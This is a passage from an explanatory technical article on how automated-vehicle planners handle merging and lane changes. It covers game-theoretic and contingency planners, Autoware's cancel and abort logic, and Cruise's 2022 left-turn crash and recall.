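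Other researchers make larger trees faster to solve. Zheng and colleagues report that recent planners split the problem into parts, solve them in parallel and then adjust the solutions until their shared openings match. Some of these planners take tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with hidden road users. The method needs careful tuning, and solving time still depends on the size of the tree.

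Learned planners can avoid listing the combinations. CoPlanner, a 2026 system by Zhong and colleagues, generates movements for several vehicles together, with a shared opening and different continuations. According to Zheng and colleagues, it does not guarantee recursive feasibility, always branches at a fixed time and weights every scenario equally. It can produce varied continuations quickly, but a separate check would still have to confirm that each one leaves the car a way out.

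## Merging into dense traffic: planners that count on influencing the other driver

A car that merges only into gaps that are safe whatever the other drivers do may never get into dense traffic. Suppose the vehicles in the lane next to a slip road are moving at 10 m/s with 12 m between them. A 5 m long car that must keep one second's distance (10 m) in front and behind needs a 25 m gap.

A driver who brakes gently, at 1 m/s², from 10 m/s to 8 m/s opens the missing 13 m in about 7.5 s. Some planners therefore predict how other drivers will respond to the car and choose movements that encourage them to make room. The car can then merge into traffic that would otherwise shut it out, but it needs a fallback in case a driver does not respond as predicted.

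### The frozen robot argument

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in complex enough surroundings rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. One possible explanation is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, until the places where people might be fill the whole room. If so, better predictions would solve the problem.

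Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect predictions of how people would move without the robot would not be enough. Suppose several people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner knows exactly which path each would take if the robot were not there. Those paths leave no opening, so the robot has to go around the whole group, even if the people would have stepped aside. The planner lacks a model of how people respond to the robot. On the slip road, a planner with a perfect forecast of undisturbed traffic would still find only 12 m gaps.

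Trautman's planner instead predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming that they all help to avoid collisions. He tested it in a Caltech dining hall during busy periods, collecting data on 488 runs. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution can be dangerous as well as slow. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

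These results show that people usually make room, but not that a particular person will. This uncertainty matters less for an indoor robot at walking pace than for a car at 20 m/s, which needs 56 m to stop. A merging car can use a cooperation model to choose which gap to try, but it still needs a fallback if the driver behind that gap keeps going.

*Frozone* (2020) presents a method for reducing freezing without assuming that anyone cooperates, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. It accepts that avoiding freezing completely in denser crowds is difficult. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the original definition of freezing is too narrow, because robots already perform badly at densities where they can still move. Its examples include an automated car creeping across an intersection and a robot joining a stream of pedestrians too quickly.

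### Estimating who will give way

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, built a controller for a car whose lane is ending. It treats each neighbouring driver as either a leader, who intends to go first, or a follower, who intends to yield. A leader can be behind the merging car. The two types choose their trajectories as follows:

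follower: γ_f* = argmax over γ_f of min over γ_l of R_f(γ_l, γ_f)

leader: γ_l* = argmax over γ_l of min over γ_f in Γ_f* of R_l(γ_l, γ_f)

Here γ is a trajectory and *R* is a driver's total reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and keeping a comfortable distance. The follower considers everything the leader might do and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case reward. Γ_f* is the set of trajectories a follower would pick by this rule. The leader expects the other driver to choose from that set and picks its own best trajectory accordingly.

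The car starts by assuming a 50% chance that each neighbour is a leader. It compares the neighbour's movements with what a leader and a follower would have done, and updates the estimate with Bayes' rule. It then chooses from 162 trajectories, some of which begin a lane change and abandon it partway. For each trajectory, it predicts how a leader and a follower would respond.

The reward also makes the car accept gaps near the end of the lane that it would earlier have rejected as uncomfortable, because leaving the road carries a large penalty. A collision carries an even larger one. In the model, leaders foresee that the car is about to move over, so they slow down for their own safety.

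Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 30 minutes of recorded morning traffic from US Highway 101, using it to replace the merging driver in each of the 198 merges they found. It merged successfully in 193 cases (97.5%), failed to merge before the lane ended in four and collided in one. In one of the successful merges, the car first sped up to get ahead of a truck, then detected that the truck was not yielding and slowed to merge behind it, much as the human driver in the recording had done.

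The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for the car. This made the test harder than real traffic, where a driver might have prevented the collision. But the test was also easier in one way, because the recorded drivers had been responding to a human who merged at the same place, and any gap they opened for that person was also there for the controller. The recording cannot show whether the car's own movements would have led anyone to yield.

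The controller's safety limit is also weak as a fallback. It allows a trajectory if the estimated probability of an unsafe state is no more than about 10%. With one neighbour, the car may therefore take a path that would hit a leader once it is 90% sure that the driver is a follower, and reaching that confidence may take only two observations. The car can abandon the lane change later if it still has a safe way to do so, but the controller doesn't require trajectories to preserve one.

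### A game combined with a trajectory tree

*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) describes a planner that treats merging as a game with another driver and prepares for more than one outcome. Its upper layer plans 5 s ahead. The car picks a gap and decides each second whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or "probe" by moving to an intermediate line between the two lanes. The other driver either asserts their position or yields.

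The planner simulates the traffic for every combination of choices and records each side's scores in a table. It then looks for Nash equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone, and Stackelberg equilibria, where one side chooses first and the other makes the best response.

The simulated drivers begin to respond before the merging car reaches their lane. Each behaves as if the car were already in front of them, at a distance of

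d = |x_l − x_f| · β^(2|y_l − y_f|/w)

where |*x*_l − *x*_f| is the real distance along the road, |*y*_l − *y*_f| is the distance across it and *w* is the width of a lane. A higher β describes a driver who is less willing to yield. If β is 3, a car 10 m ahead counts as 90 m ahead while it stays in the middle of its own lane, 30 m when it is halfway across and 10 m once it has moved over. The planner can therefore make a simulated driver leave more room by moving sideways.

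The lower layer builds a trajectory tree with one branch for each equilibrium and updates it ten times a second. The tree splits only once, at the start, and the planner can violate its collision constraints by incurring a penalty. Zhang and colleagues leave a proof of recursive feasibility to future work, so the tree makes a viable fallback likely but doesn't guarantee one.

They tested the planner on 100 recorded motorway merges, each lasting 4 s. They ran every merge once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements and once with simulated drivers who reacted to the car. The table gives the collisions listed in the 2023 version of the paper.

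| Planner | Collisions with recorded vehicles (of 100) | Collisions with reacting vehicles (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Game with a trajectory tree | 0 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium, single plan | 0 | 0 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, single plan | 1 | 0 |
| Assumes that others always yield | 1 | 0 |
| iLQGame, an earlier game-based planner | 5 | 1 |
| PGame, another game-based planner | 6 | 2 |

The difference between no collisions and one means little. A planner that crashed in 1% of merges would still complete 100 merges without a collision 37% of the time. The last column is more informative, because the planner that assumes others always yield had a perfect record there. Simulated drivers who brake for the car can hide the danger of that assumption, which is the fault a merging planner most needs to avoid.

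### Contingency games

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, put the game and the tree into a single calculation. The car solves

minimise Σ_θ b(θ) J^R(z_θ^R, z_θ^H), with the same controls on every branch before t_b

while, for every intention θ, the other road user solves

minimise J_θ^H(z_θ^R, z_θ^H)

Here *b*(θ) is the estimated probability of intention θ, *J* is a cost, *z*^R and *z*^H are the trajectories of the car and the other road user, and *t*_b is the branching time. Many tree planners use a fixed forecast of the other driver on each branch. In a contingency game, the driver modeled on each branch responds to the car's plan for that branch, and the car accounts for this response.

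Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by imagining that the other road user follows each predicted path in turn. They then find the first moment when these observations would make the intention clear. With two possible intentions, this means about 96% certainty. The estimate assumes that the other person acts perfectly rationally and does not change plans, so someone who hesitates may reveal their intention later than the car expects.

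The simulations had a car approach a pedestrian in the road or overtake on a motorway, starting from 70 different positions in each case. Planners that considered several intentions failed in fewer than 1% of runs, however erratic the simulated people were. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. The contingency game was also more efficient than a planner that assumed the uncertainty would never clear up. When the probabilities were fairly even, it planned to inch forward.

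A single branching time is unrealistic when there are several people, because one may reveal their intention well before another. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch separately for each person. In 100 simulations of a robot passing two people, one behind the other, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. It also cut the average computing time per step from 1.72 s to 0.46 s, which is still longer than the 0.2 s of movement each step represented.

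Some of the remaining failures show how a robot can lose its fallback. In one type, the way the robot dealt with the first person left it no path past the second, so it stopped. In another, the solver ran out of iterations before its branches agreed, and the robot followed a plan that did not meet the safety constraint and came too close to someone.

All these games depend on what the planner assumes other people want. Zheng and colleagues warn that performance is highly sensitive to the costs assigned to other drivers. Peters and colleagues also assume that only the car is uncertain about the situation, while the other person knows it fully and acts rationally. In practice, a driver may not have noticed the car, so the planner needs a branch in which the driver does not respond to it at all.

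### Two drivers and one gap

The following table shows the possible outcomes when an automated car and another driver approach the same gap. Each outcome has two invented penalties in seconds, the car's first and the driver's second. A crash counts as 1,000 s for each.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 0, 2 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Car waits | 6, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Car edges forward, ready to return | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |

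There are two Nash equilibria, one in which the car goes and the driver yields, and one in which the driver goes and the car waits. The cost functions alone do not determine which occurs, so the outcome also depends on factors such as who has priority, who is ahead and what each expects of the other.

If the driver knows that the car always waits, they lose no time by going and 3 s by yielding, so a driver who cares only about time will go. The same is true if the driver knows that a car edging over will always return to its lane. A fallback that other drivers know about therefore gives them a reason not to yield. This is a bigger problem for a fleet of recognisable robotaxis than for one timid human driver, because people can learn how the whole fleet behaves from a few encounters.

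The car could try to solve this by giving up its fallback. If it speeds up until it can no longer stop, a driver who notices has to yield to avoid a crash. But the driver may be looking at a phone or take 2.5 s to react. With the values in the table, committing this way is better than edging forward only if fewer than about one driver in 1,000 fails to yield. If a crash counts as a million seconds (about 12 days), the limit is one in a million.

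Edging forward is useful because the car does not know whether the driver will yield. A car that knew should go if the driver would yield and wait otherwise, so edging forward is not part of either equilibrium. With these costs, edging forward is the best choice when the chance of the driver yielding is between about 17% and 99.9%.

The tests of these planners could not show whether drivers take advantage of a cautious car, because the other vehicles were recorded or simulated and did not adapt after encountering it. The table also leaves out courtesy, which leads many drivers to let others in despite a small delay to themselves. A company whose cars often get stuck still has a reason to make them more assertive, although NHTSA's finding of "inappropriate assertiveness" at Avride shows that regulators may object. A car can be firm without giving up the fallback by keeping the option of stopping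 until the other driver has opened a gap, then taking it promptly.

### When the car misreads the other driver

A planner that acts on its estimate of a driver's intention can fail if the driver's early movements are misleading. In examples from both simulations by Peters and colleagues, the first observations favoured the wrong intention. A planner that prepared only for the most likely intention collided with the other road user. The contingency game started with the same wrong belief but also planned for the other intention, so it avoided a collision without braking excessively.

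In one of the recorded merges used by Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle slowed for the first second, as if to let the merging car in, and then sped up. All three planners they compared in this case began to change lanes and later tried to cancel the maneuver. The planner that assumed others always yield reacted too late and crashed. The minimum time to collision, assuming the vehicles held their current speeds and headings, was 4.1 s with the trajectory tree and 2.5 s with the single Nash plan.

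The way planners update their estimates can make such mistakes last longer. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that a driver does not change their mind during the merge. Suppose a planner starts from even odds and makes five observations, each three times as likely if the driver will yield. The estimated probability that the driver will yield rises to 99.6%. If the driver then decides not to yield, and each new observation favours that conclusion just as strongly, the estimate falls below 90% only after four more observations.

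Liu and colleagues' controller looks four steps ahead, and they advise that the four steps together last at least as long as the 3 s lane change. Each step would then last at least 0.75 s, so four observations would take at least 3 s, and the lane change could be over by then. The car can easily reduce this delay by allowing a 5% chance at every step that the driver has changed their mind. A single contrary observation then lowers the estimate to about 80%.

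A driver could also mislead the car on purpose. A deception game models this by adding the car's beliefs to the kind of game that the Stanford researchers solved, in which an opponent tries to cause a collision. The opponent can choose movements that give the car a false belief as well as ones that bring the vehicles together. The car needs an escape route from every combination of positions and beliefs that can result.

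Such a calculation can also account for the ground the other driver loses by pretending to yield. They have to slow down to look convincing, which opens the gap a little. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then accelerates at the same rate for another falls back 2 m, far less than the 13 m the car was waiting for in the dense traffic described above. A planner that waits for the gap itself, rather than for signs that the driver intends to open one, is much harder to fool.

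### Edging forward while the way back stays open

A car can test a driver's intention by moving towards the lane marking without crossing it. Liu and colleagues assume that their car does this with its indicator on at the start of every forced merge, so that other drivers know it needs to merge. Zhang and colleagues' planner includes a reward for gaining information, which favours probing when the other driver's intention is uncertain. Because the planner is cautious, their car ended the 4 s tests with recorded vehicles slightly further from the middle of the new lane, at an average of 1.21 m compared with 1.13 m for the planner that assumed others would yield.

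The movement should be early and easy to read. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) describes simulations in which a robot and a person approach each other head-on. When the robot showed early on which side it would pass, both moved aside. When its intention was less clear, the person swayed back and forth before choosing a side. With a very conservative planner, the robot froze almost at once and the person did most of the avoiding.

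The movement should also be slow. An automated car that moves 0.6 m towards the marking at 0.3 m/s takes 2 s and ends up about 1 m from a vehicle alongside. At that speed, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires only about 0.8 m with the values used earlier.

The car also has to find out whether the other driver will yield while it can still stop. The car on the 120 m slip road keeps that option for 4 s if it slows gently from 20 m/s. If it spends 2 s edging over, the driver responds 1 s later, and the car needs another 0.5 s to measure the slowing, it knows after 3.5 s that the driver has begun to yield. It then has 0.5 s left to decide whether to merge. If the gap is still too small to enter, the car should keep slowing so that it can still stop.

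A driver who takes 2.5 s to respond would not visibly slow until 5 s. By then the autonomous car must already be braking for the end of the lane, even though this driver was about to let it in. The autonomous car can straighten up, stop and try to merge in front of another driver, but merging from a standstill will take a much larger gap.

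## Autoware's lane-change module: cancel, abort or carry on

Autoware is open-source driving software whose lane-change module has several fallbacks. Its developers publish the rules and default settings for each, so readers can calculate how long each fallback stays available to the car.

Shinpei Kato started Autoware at Nagoya University in 2015. According to *Autoware Foundation Open Alliance for Autonomous Driving* (2018), more than 100 companies were using it by 2018, when Tier IV, Apex.AI and Linaro set up a non-profit foundation to develop it. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning component design* describes Autoware as a platform for others to extend. Autoware's basic functions cover lane changes in "relatively safe and simple situations", and it does not aim to guarantee absolute safety.

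Autoware 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026, according to the Autoware Foundation's *News* page. It lets users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one, but the Autoware Foundation's *Architecture 2.0* says the rule-based planner, which contains the lane-change module, is still the default. Users who choose the learned planner lose the module's cancel and abort logic. The developers wrote a safety gate to reject unsafe trajectories, but version 2.0.0 does not run it yet, so a separate validator has to check the learned planner's output.

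### Preparing and approving a lane change

The module activates when the car is not in the lane its route requires. The lane markings must permit a change, and by default the module avoids changing lanes at traffic lights, crosswalks and intersections. The Autoware Foundation's *Lane Change design* divides each candidate path into a preparation phase, in which the car stays in its lane with its indicator on, and a lane-changing phase, in which it moves into the new lane.

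Preparation lasts 4 s at first. If the module finds no acceptable path, it gradually shortens this to 2 s while the indicator keeps flashing. The distance the car covers while preparing is

d = vt + ½at²

where *v* is its speed, *a* its acceleration and *t* the duration of the phase. A car holding 10 m/s (36 km/h) covers 40 m in 4 s.

In the lane-changing phase, the default settings limit sideways acceleration to between 0.4 and 0.65 m/s², and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to 0.5 m/s³. Within these limits, the car takes 6.1 to 6.8 s to move 3.5 m sideways. The whole manoeuvre therefore lasts about 10 s and covers about 100 m at 10 m/s.

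The module normally plans with the highest forward acceleration it allows. If space is short, it samples other paths by varying the preparation time, the forward acceleration (from −1 to 1 m/s²) and the sideways acceleration. It has 50 ms to find one. A path is valid if it fits the road, for example by ending before the lane does. The module can approve a path by itself only if the path is also safe.

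The module tests safety by comparing the path with the predicted movements of nearby vehicles, using a version of the RSS safe distance. By default, it considers every path predicted for each vehicle, not only the most likely one. This would help against an error like the one behind Google's bus crash, as long as at least one predicted path showed the other driver not yielding.

The default values are cautious. They give the driver behind 2 s to react, add a 1 s margin, and set the braking that follows at only 1 m/s², a third of the figure in Regulation 157. If the car merges at 10 m/s in front of a vehicle doing 15 m/s, and that vehicle does not accelerate during those 3 s, the safe distance is about 108 m.

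Engineers can also require a human operator to approve every lane change. The operator may be in the car or connected remotely.

### When an approved path becomes unsafe

The module keeps checking a path after approving it, but with looser values: a reaction time of 1.5 s for the driver behind, a margin of 0.8 s and braking of 2 m/s². In the same example, the safe distance falls from 108 m to about 41 m.

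The difference between the two sets of values keeps the car from giving up a lane change whenever traffic shifts slightly. The Autoware Foundation says that bringing them closer together makes the car more likely to cancel a lane change and less likely to complete one. The looser values rest on the optimistic assumption that the driver behind will brake twice as hard as the vehicle in front.

The module counts the checks that find the path unsafe and triggers a fallback only when the count exceeds ten. At ten checks a second, the eleventh unsafe result comes one second after the first, and a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m in that time. Waiting stops a flickering measurement from making the car swing between two paths, but it also delays the response to real dangers.

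The module then has three possible responses.

| Response | When it applies | What the car does | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | During preparation | Goes back to following its original lane | On |
| Abort | While moving across, if it can still return | Follows a new path back to its lane | Off |
| Cruise or stop | When it cannot cancel or abort | Continues the lane change while other modules control its speed | Used whenever the others are unavailable |

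A car running the default settings therefore has no programmed way to return to its original lane once it starts to move across, so it continues the lane change even if another driver refuses to yield.

Cancelling also makes the module restart and lose its stored data, so the preparation time returns to 4 s. A car that cancels near the end of its lane may not have enough road left for many more attempts.

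### How long the car can still return

Before the car cancels or aborts, the module checks that it can get back without an abrupt manoeuvre. The car's outline must be inside the lane now, and must still be inside it after the car has travelled a further

d_est = vΔt

where Δt is 3 s by default. Engineers can allow the outline to overhang the lane boundary slightly, but the default tolerance is zero.

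If the car passes this test while moving across, and engineers have switched on the abort function, the module bends the approved path back towards the original lane. Two distances along the path define the return:

d_start = vΔt

d_end = v(Δt + t_end)

The default for *t*_end is also 3 s. At 10 m/s, the car continues along the lane-change path for the first 3 s, or 30 m, then steers back and reaches the middle of its lane after 60 m in total. The second position in the test is therefore where the car would start to steer back.

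These settings leave almost no opportunity for an abort. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. Under the default limits on sideways movement, it reaches the lane marking about 2 s after it starts to move sideways. Because the test covers the next 3 s, it fails about 1 s before the car starts to move sideways. Switching on the abort function would make little difference unless engineers also reduced Δt or the car was travelling well below its planned speed.

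The same test shortens the time for cancelling, and the car has less of that time the longer it has waited for a gap with its indicator on. With 4 s of preparation, the car can cancel during roughly the first 3 s, but with 2 s it can cancel only during the first second, and the counter may use up all of that.

If engineers set Δt to 1 s, the car could abort until about 1 s after it started to move across. At 10 m/s, it would begin to steer back after 10 m and finish after 40 m. But the test covers only the car's present position and the start of the return, when the car is still drifting outwards, so its side could cross the marking before it turned back.

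The Autoware Foundation warns that the return path may also overshoot the far side of the original lane, which is dangerous if the next lane carries oncoming traffic. It adds that a bus might behave quite differently from a small car. The module does not check whether the return would endanger a vehicle coming up from behind in the original lane, so the Foundation does not guarantee that the path is safe. Restricting aborts to cars that have not yet left their lane reduces this risk, because a following driver is less likely to have moved into the space beside a car that is still in the way.

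For safety reasons, the developers have done only limited real-world testing of the abort, and they describe its limit on sideways jerk as arbitrary. The default is 1,000 m/s³, or 2,000 times the value for an ordinary lane change, so in practice there is no limit. Leaving the abort off by default is therefore reasonable, but users who need this fallback have to tune and test it themselves.

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested Autoware and three other open-source systems in simulation. They set up each test so that a safe response existed, and included merges in which the arriving traffic had priority. They found major defects in all four systems. Most of the accidents happened because the software overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching a conflict carefully to trying to get through it.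 A planner that makes this mistake will commit to a merge when it should stop.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that a more recent version of Autoware passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence. It had no collisions when another vehicle cut in, but overreacted in 81% of those cases. These tests measure how Autoware responds to other people's manoeuvres, so they are little evidence of whether it can safely abandon its own.

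### Vehicles ahead and vehicles behind

The module's safety check is less strict for a vehicle ahead in the new lane than for one behind. When the module rechecks an approved path against a vehicle ahead, it tries several rates of deceleration, five by default. The path counts as unsafe only if none of them would keep the car clear of that vehicle.

The lane-change module outputs the path with its original speeds and relies on separate modules to slow the car, either by stopping it for obstacles or by keeping it a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car therefore has a fallback while it is changing lanes, provided those modules react in time and the car can brake as hard as the check assumed.

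No such fallback exists for a vehicle behind. The stopping and cruise modules respond only to what is ahead, and braking would usually make matters worse. The lane-change module checks vehicles behind using only the planned speeds, which is the right choice because assuming a response that the car may not make would be unsafe. But if that check fails after the point of no return, the module can only carry on.

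Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and another vehicle is 35 m behind it in the target lane, at the same speed. The safe distance is 30 m, so the module approves the lane change. One second before the car starts to move across, the return test begins to fail and the other driver accelerates at 2 m/s² to 15 m/s.

About 2 s later, the check finds the path unsafe. The car is still inside its own lane and has about a second before it reaches the marking, but the module has no manoeuvre for returning. When the car reaches the middle of the new lane, 7 s after the other driver began to accelerate, the other vehicle is about 6 m behind and closing at 5 m/s. To avoid a collision, the other driver has to brake immediately at 2 m/s² or more.

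The car was probably in a viable state for most of the time before it reached the marking, since it could have straightened out and stayed in its lane. The Munich planner would have kept that option and verified it in every cycle. Autoware's module gives it up several seconds early, because it treats a return as possible only if the car can first follow the lane-change path for another 3 s.

Like Avride's software updates, Autoware's default settings protect mainly before the car begins to move over. They require long gaps, so the car is less likely to need to return to its original lane. A driver who accelerates unexpectedly can still close the gap during a 10 s manoeuvre.

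Autoware's validator, which checks the trajectory before it goes to the steering and brakes, includes a rear collision checker that is on by default. The checker may catch some of these conflicts, but the car still needs a way back to its original lane, because stopping halfway into the new lane would leave it in the path of the vehicle behind.

### Stopping before the lane ends

If the module cannot find a safe path, it adds a stop to the route the car is already following. Near the end of a lane, the car has to stop early enough to leave room for a later lane change. Autoware calculates the minimum distance for that change by adding the preparation distance, the distance needed to move across at the lowest permitted speed, and a small buffer.

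The lowest speed is 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) by default. A car accelerating from a standstill at 1 m/s² reaches it in about 4 m. Moving across a 3.5 m lane then takes about 17 m at the highest permitted sideways acceleration. With the 2 m buffer, the car must therefore stop about 23 m before the lane ends.

On the 120 m slip road, this makes the point of no return come earlier. A car doing 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² can hold its speed for 2 s before braking, instead of 3.2 s, but it will have space to pull away and merge when a gap appears.

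With the default values, though, a car merging at 2.78 m/s needs a gap of about 256 m to a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s. The defaults suit slower roads better, because the module checks only 200 m back along the new lane by default. It could therefore approve a merge in front of a vehicle 210 m away, which is too close by its own formula.

The module classifies the car as stuck if it has moved slower than 0.1 m/s for more than 3 s. The car can then attempt a lane change near a crosswalk or intersection, where it would normally wait. The Autoware Foundation states that the safety check is more relaxed for a stuck car at the end of its lane or behind an obstacle. However, the default values listed for a stuck car are the same as the normal ones, so the required gap does not shrink unless engineers change them.

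Assuming that the driver behind could brake at 3 m/s² after a total delay of 1.5 s would shrink the required gap from 256 m to about 93 m. The car would find an opening much sooner, but the approaching driver would have to react faster and brake harder. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the approaching driver's brakes and reactions don't improve while the car waits. A stationary car is already in a viable state if nobody runs into it, so the main reason to relax the check is to keep traffic moving.

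If there is no valid path from where the car has stopped, the module can compute a terminal path, which starts at the last point where a lane change is possible and connects to the new lane. This feature is on by default. The module does not ensure that the terminal path is safe, so a human operator has to approve it.

In an example on the Autoware Foundation's *Cooperation* page, a car has to make two lane changes before turning left at an intersection. It completes the first, but an obstacle prevents the second, so it stops in the wrong lane before the intersection. An operator can override the software and force the lane change.

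This operator has a much easier task than the operators in Avride's cars, because the car is stationary, so there is time to look around. But a remote operator might not see a motorcycle behind a van, and a command to force the lane change takes effect even if the software has rejected it. The standard interface for sending these commands from outside applications has not been released, so a company may need to build its own connection to Autoware's internal controls.

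### After a missed lane change

A car that cannot change lanes before a turn could often drive straight on and take another route, but Autoware does not reroute on its own. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Mission Planner*, the software that chooses the route ignores other vehicles and roadworks. It computes a route when it receives a destination or a set of checkpoints, then keeps that route until it receives new ones.

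The route can change while the car is driving only if someone requests a different one, an emergency requires the car to pull over at the roadside, or a planning module moves the destination slightly, for instance to avoid a parked vehicle. A missed lane change does not change the route, so the car stops and waits for a gap or an operator, even if the road ahead is clear.

A company could write software that notices when a car is stuck and requests a new route, but it would have to act early. Autoware can accept a new route during automated driving only if engineers have allowed this and the new route branches off far enough ahead. The Autoware Foundation requires this distance because the safety check for rerouting is less thorough than the checks on the car's trajectory. A car that has already stopped just before the junction may be too close to switch.

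A person can also shift the route's preferred lane to the left or right with a tool described in the Autoware Foundation's *Manual Lane Change Handler*. The tool rejects the shift if the next stretch of road is a turn or the last lane of the route, so that the car can still reach its destination. A driver who misses a turn would usually accept a detour of a few minutes, but this tool cannot be used to make a car stopped just before a turn skip it and take a detour.

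## When braking was the wrong fallback: Cruise's left-turn crash and rear-end collisions

On the night of 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco braked hard partway through a left turn and stopped, and an oncoming Toyota Prius drove into it. Most of the planners described so far use stopping as their last fallback, but here stopping left the car in the Prius's path. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled the software that August. It issued another recall in 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly with someone close behind.

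### Hard braking in the middle of a left turn

The Cruise car was heading east on Geary Boulevard towards Spruce Street, according to the collision report in the AI Incident Database. It was making an unprotected left turn, one without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. The Prius was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software then predicted that the Prius would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision and leave the Prius room to turn. But the Prius moved out of the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right quarter panel, the bodywork around the back wheel. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson,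 2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

The point of impact suggests that the car had almost cleared the Prius's path. If it was turning at a constant 5 m/s (11 mph) and its tail had 5 m left to clear, it would have been out of the way in one second. If it instead braked at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, it would have stopped after 1.1 s and 3.6 m, with its last 1.4 m still in the Prius's path.

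Cruise's report does not give its car's speed or the distance between the cars, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the car stopped "before fully completing its turn", according to Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating Cruise autonomous taxi crash in San Francisco*.

### Why the middle of a junction is a bad place to stop

A car waiting to turn left can safely stand still before it enters the oncoming lanes, and it can usually stop again once its rear has cleared them. In between, it blocks oncoming drivers who have priority and may be too close to stop. A driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 27 m to stop from 25 mph and 58 m from 40 mph.

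Once the car can no longer stop safely, Müller and Buchholz's merging planner keeps to its chosen trajectory, whereas Cruise's reflexive planner could interrupt a turn.

The safest time to decide is therefore before the car enters the oncoming lanes. Suppose the car needs 3 s from that point to clear the lanes, and an oncoming car is 45 m away. At 25 mph, the oncoming car arrives after 4 s, when the lanes are clear. At 40 mph, it arrives after 2.5 s and the two collide. A planner that predicts oncoming drivers will obey the speed limit would start this turn, and by the time it measured the other car's actual speed, it might be too late to stop in a safe place. Cruise's report does not indicate when its software detected that the Prius was speeding.

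### Would finishing the turn have been safer?

Finishing the turn would probably have avoided the actual collision, since the Prius hit only the rear of the Cruise car. Continuing would have been riskier if the Prius had turned right, because both cars would then have been heading into Spruce Street.

However, the Prius could not have made that turn at 40 mph. A car limited to 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration can take a corner with a 10 m radius at no more than about 20 mph. If the Prius had met the Cruise car head-on at that speed, with the Cruise car doing 11 mph, the closing speed would have been 31 mph. By stopping, the Cruise car risked being hit in the side at 40 mph.

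Suppose harm rises with the square of the closing speed, and that stopping leads to a collision only if the Prius doesn't turn right, while continuing leads to one only if it does. Stopping is then better only if the chance that the Prius turns right is above about 62%. Most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, so Cruise's choice is defensible if the software considered only the lane.

The Prius's speed was evidence against a right turn. To slow from 40 mph to 20 mph at 4 m/s², a car needs about 30 m. Suppose the planner begins with a 95% estimate that the Prius will turn, and the Prius is still going 40 mph when it is 30 m from the corner. If a driver going straight is 20 times as likely as a turning driver to be going that fast there, the estimate falls to 49%. The Prius is then 1.7 s from the corner, and the Cruise car in the earlier example needs only 1 s to get clear.

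The car had no safe place to stop near the middle of the junction. With its tail in the through lane, it was exposed to an oncoming driver going straight, and a little further forward it would have blocked one turning right. To avoid both risks, it had to wait before entering the oncoming lanes or drive far enough down Spruce Street for a turning driver to stop behind it.

Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. This suggests that a safe path was available, but Cruise does not describe it, so it is unclear whether the new software would have finished the turn.

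The Munich planner might have made the same error. Going straight from a right-turn lane is illegal, so a prediction limited to legal behaviour could have excluded that path until the Prius began to take it.

### Cruise's defence and NHTSA's concern

Cruise argued that its car had to choose between two risks and took the one with "the least potential for a serious collision at the time". It also cited a police report that found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a right-turn lane.

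Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. A fleet making 1,000 of these turns a day would average one such crash every four months at Cruise's observed rate, or every three weeks at the top of that range. Cruise does not report how often its cars stopped mid-turn without being hit, which would be a better measure of how often the fallback left them exposed.

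NHTSA was concerned that the software could "incorrectly predict" another vehicle's path or react too little when that path suddenly changed. According to Shepardson, the agency said the law required Cruise to file the recall, which Cruise had called voluntary. A driver can be mainly to blame for a crash that better software would have avoided, so the police finding does not settle this disagreement.

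After the crash, Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars drove. It updated the software on 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns. The recall, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), covered 80 systems.

### Braking with someone close behind

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. It had three reports of crashes in which another road user approached quickly from behind, the Cruise car braked hard in response, and the road user hit it. All three cars had a human supervisor on board.

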